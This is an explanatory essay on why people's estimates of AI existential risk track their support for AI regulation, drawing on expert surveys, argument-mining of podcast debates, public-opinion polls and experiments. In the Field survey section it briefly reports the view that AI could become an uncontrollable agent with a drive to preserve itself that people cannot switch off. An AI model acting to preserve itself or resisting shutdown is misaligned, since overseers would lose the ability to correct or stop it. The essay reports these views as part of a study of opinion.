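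Slower progress gives governments more time to respond, and both optimists and pessimists on the panel gave this as a reason why speed matters. Speed therefore affects the risk estimate partly by changing what people expect from policy, so two of the four explanations operate together.

It is less clear whether expecting rapid progress makes people want strict rules. Rapid progress would make rules more urgent, but it may also make powerful governments more frightening. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Someone who takes that chance seriously might give a high risk estimate and still oppose letting a government decide who may build AI.

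### Tools, agents and the off switch

Beliefs about how hard AI is to control may also lie behind both kinds of opinion. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Experts in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

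Experts who held these different views of AI also differed on when to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The experts rated the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

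When to build AGI is nearly a question about rules. The result has several possible explanations. People may want AGI soon because they think they could switch it off, or wanting it soon may lead them to think so. Both answers may also come from their basic picture of AI, as a tool or as an agent.

Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, so their concern may have come before their knowledge of the research.

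In a small experiment within the survey, each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, one of them by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics merely lack information, although people learn little about a field from a five-minute text. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

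The clusters may also look more distinct in this sample than among AI experts generally. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

### Where opposing arguments divide

A survey can show that beliefs go together without showing how people connect them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied these connections by using several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and value judgments. They also added premises that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

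On existential risk, the models compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and found that 82% contradicted each other. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. About 40% of these were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values.

Koçak and colleagues compared Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the risk is exaggerated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences improving alongside it. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential disaster. The study found that four of the two men's other disagreements would disappear if they agreed on whether AI's abilities will grow slowly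 enough for safety measures to keep pace.

Someone's answer to that question also affects what they think regulators could achieve, so it is a plausible common cause of both kinds of opinion. But Koçak and colleagues studied public statements, and speakers may not mention the reasons that persuaded them. For example, an investor who doubts the danger because he dislikes regulation would presumably talk about forecasts too.

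The study also offers a limited test of whether trust in long chains of argument could lie behind both kinds of opinion. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration distrusted such chains. Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. This difference is too small to matter much. If each premise independently had a 90% chance of being true, the longer argument would hold 54% of the time and the shorter one 56%.

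How far people trust each step of a long argument could affect both their risk estimates and their views on governance. Someone who gives each of six steps a 95% chance of being right will think the whole argument 74% likely to be right, while someone who gives each step 70% will think it 12% likely. The second person will probably give a low risk estimate and also doubt the long argument that a treaty would work. But she should be equally suspicious of a long argument that the treaty would backfire, so her doubts needn't turn her against rules.

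### Surveys that ask the same people about risk, trust and rules

Trust in institutions can push the two opinions in opposite directions. Trusting the government may make someone less worried about AI but more willing to let the government regulate it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of both in a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults.

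They measured perceived risk by how strongly people agreed with four statements, one about human extinction and three about harm to themselves, to Americans and to future generations. They also measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced kinds of AI. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for a slowdown and 0.64 with support for bans. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship between two answers, and 1 means a perfect one.)

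Bullock and colleagues then controlled for people's age, gender, race, income, education, politics, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself. On a comparable scale, the links fell only to 0.49 and 0.59. So differences in politics and trust, as the survey measured them, account for only a small part of the link between fear of AI and support for restrictions.

People who trusted the government more saw slightly less risk, with a correlation of −0.12. After controlling for other factors, they were also somewhat more likely to support a slowdown and bans. Without those controls, trust in government was almost unrelated to support, partly because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and those who trusted companies more tended to support a slowdown less. Two of the three questions in the trust measure were about whether governments have the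 power to regulate AI, so the measure partly reflects whether people think rules could work.

The survey analysis didn't adjust for how fast people expected AI to improve or how hard they thought it would be to control. These beliefs are the most plausible common causes, so they could still explain the remaining link. The link could also come partly from some people's tendency to agree with any survey statement, since agreement counted as the worried answer on every statement about risk and bans. The slowdown measure, which included one statement worded the other way, had a weaker link with risk, as this explanation would predict.

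The results may also provide little evidence about p(doom). Respondents agreed less with the statement about extinction than with the other three, so most of the fear was about lesser harms.

A larger and more recent survey found a similar result for risk but a different one for trust. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* covered 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulation was linked to perceived risk, as the first section mentioned, and was higher among people who knew more about AI. Neither trust in government nor political ideology made a difference. The analysis also controlled for country, age, gender, education, income, occupation and trust in technology firms. The results on trust may differ because almost anyone can agree that AI needs some regulation, whereas supporting a ban means giving a government much more power.

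In Germany, people's views of existing AI rules were correlated with both their support for regulation and their level of concern. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 93% of those who thought current regulation too lax supported legal requirements for AI, against 73% of those who thought it too strict. Of those who thought it too lax, 60% were strongly concerned, against 29% of those who thought it appropriate. But thinking the rules too lax is almost the same as wanting stricter ones, so we can learn little from these correlations about where either opinion comes from.

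### Politics and unwelcome remedies

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that people's fears about different hazards are related because they reflect the same worldview. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies this theory to American opinion on AI and road safety. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and others developed Douglas and Wildavsky's theory into the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to accept claims about danger that fit their group's values. For example, an individualist who dislikes being told what to do may play down a danger that calls for collective action.

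Individualism could plausibly shape both risk estimates and policy views on AI as well. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier research in which individualism predicted more positive attitudes to AI, and individualists have an obvious reason to dislike regulation. People's general attitude to new technology could also shape both. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI varied with whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation.

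Party politics has so far influenced views on AI less than views on climate change. Among Bullock and colleagues' respondents, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff describes early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan, but asks whether that will last. It may not, since PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that a voter's party now tends to predict their view of technology regulation. If people begin to take both their risk estimates and their policy views from their party, the two will become more closely correlated even if nobody learns anything new about AI.

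Politics can also lead people to reason as the investor does, doubting a problem because they dislike the remedy. Campbell and Kay tested this on climate change in *Solution Aversion* (2014). Participants read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and a proposed response. When the response was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it was a free-market measure such as green technology, 55% did, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014). Democrats' answers didn't depend on the response. But in a similar experiment on crime, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

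The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the figures for Republicans probably rest on a few dozen people per version. Later evidence is mixed. *Not My Pandemic*, an experiment with 438 Americans, found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of Covid-19 when the researchers emphasised government regulation, but only on some of the estimates participants gave. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024), a study of 4,000 Americans, found no evidence that motivated reasoning explained climate change denial. It didn't directly repeat Campbell and Kay's study, but it is a reason for caution about how far their result extends.

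Solution aversion is plausible for AI because some proposed remedies are drastic. Someone who hears that the danger requires a worldwide halt, with inspectors in every large data centre, has more reason to resist believing in the danger than someone who hears that it requires better insurance. Neither Bullock and colleagues nor Field varied the remedy, so their results can't show whether this happens. A direct test would give everyone the same evidence of danger, tell some people that the remedy is a halt and others that it is an insurance scheme, and then ask everyone to estimate the risk.

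### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Ordinary surveys run into the same difficulty on every subject. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. They warned that opposition to the policies might be what reduced the belief. The direction becomes clearer if researchers change one thing at random and see what else moves:

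| Explanation | What researchers change at random | What should move |
|---|---|---|
| High risk leads people to want rules | Evidence about the danger | Support for rules |
| Expected rules lower the estimate | News about whether a law will pass | The risk estimate |
| Dislike of rules lowers the estimate | The remedy attached to the same evidence | The risk estimate |
| A common cause shapes both | Evidence about that cause, such as the speed of progress | Both opinions |

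News that a strict law is coming could lower people's risk estimates for two reasons. People who think the law will work should feel safer, while people who hate it may start to doubt that there was ever a danger. Researchers could tell these reasons apart by asking people what they think of the law before they hear the news.

For AI, the evidence about the first step is good. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. In two of them, headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They don't report whether the headlines also increased support for rules.

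Changing people's beliefs doesn't always change their support for government action. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports an experiment in which learning about the scientific consensus changed people's beliefs about the climate but not their views on whether governments should act. By contrast, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. This fits the view that people want rules because they see a danger, but the messages may instead have made people like AI more, which could explain both changes. The experiment also wasn't about catastrophic risk.

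Studies that don't compare randomly chosen groups are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) followed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and they became more likely to call the risk a global priority. The higher estimates may have changed their priorities, or the speakers may have changed both. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation after hearing about AI's present problems and future risks. A second round added the attack on Hugging Face, which made catastrophe seem more plausible to them. But the script for that round also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so it isn't certain which change persuaded them.

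Researchers can also follow the same people over time. If someone's estimate rises in March and her support for rules rises in June, the estimate is more likely to have influenced the support than the other way round. Features that don't change, such as her upbringing, can't explain either rise. News could still explain both, because an event like the Hugging Face attack may raise her estimate at once but her support only after politicians start to discuss it.

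Regularly asking the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about both policy support and risk would show which tends to change first. The panel is well suited to this because it has already begun to repeat questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

A quicker method is to ask each person for both opinions under different assumptions. The panel's slow and rapid scenarios do this for risk. Adding the question "Would you favour licensing?" to each scenario would show whether beliefs about speed shape policy views too. Because each person's answers would be compared with their own, differences in politics or temperament between people couldn't produce the result. But asking for two answers may itself produce some of the difference, as with the Delphi scenarios.

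### Counting one belief twice

If a common cause shapes both a person's risk estimate and their policy view, hearing the second opinion should persuade us less than hearing the first. Suppose a minister thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The minister also thinks that 80% of advisers expect rapid progress if AI is dangerous, and 20% do if it is safe. As with the 100 people in the earlier example, the advisers' risk estimates and policy views depend only on whether they expect rapid progress.

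An adviser's risk estimate and his opinion on rules are both based only on whether he expects rapid progress. When he gives a high risk estimate, the minister should raise her probability that AI is dangerous from 50% to 68%. When he adds that strict rules are needed, she should raise it to 76%. If she treated the two opinions as separate evidence, she would reach 82%, which is more than the 80% she would reach if he told her directly that he expected rapid progress.

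The same mistake is larger with a panel. If the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 339 experts and a correlation of 0.3, that comes to about three. The correlation is invented, but experts who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues probably do make some of the same errors.

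If the forecast of rapid progress is sound, a high risk estimate and support for strict rules may both be reasonable conclusions from it. But the minister would do better to examine the forecast than to collect more opinions from people who share it. She should also look for advisers who reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Someone who expects slow progress and still wants strict rules must have another reason, perhaps a fear of misuse, which could still hold if the forecast of rapid progress turned out to be wrong.
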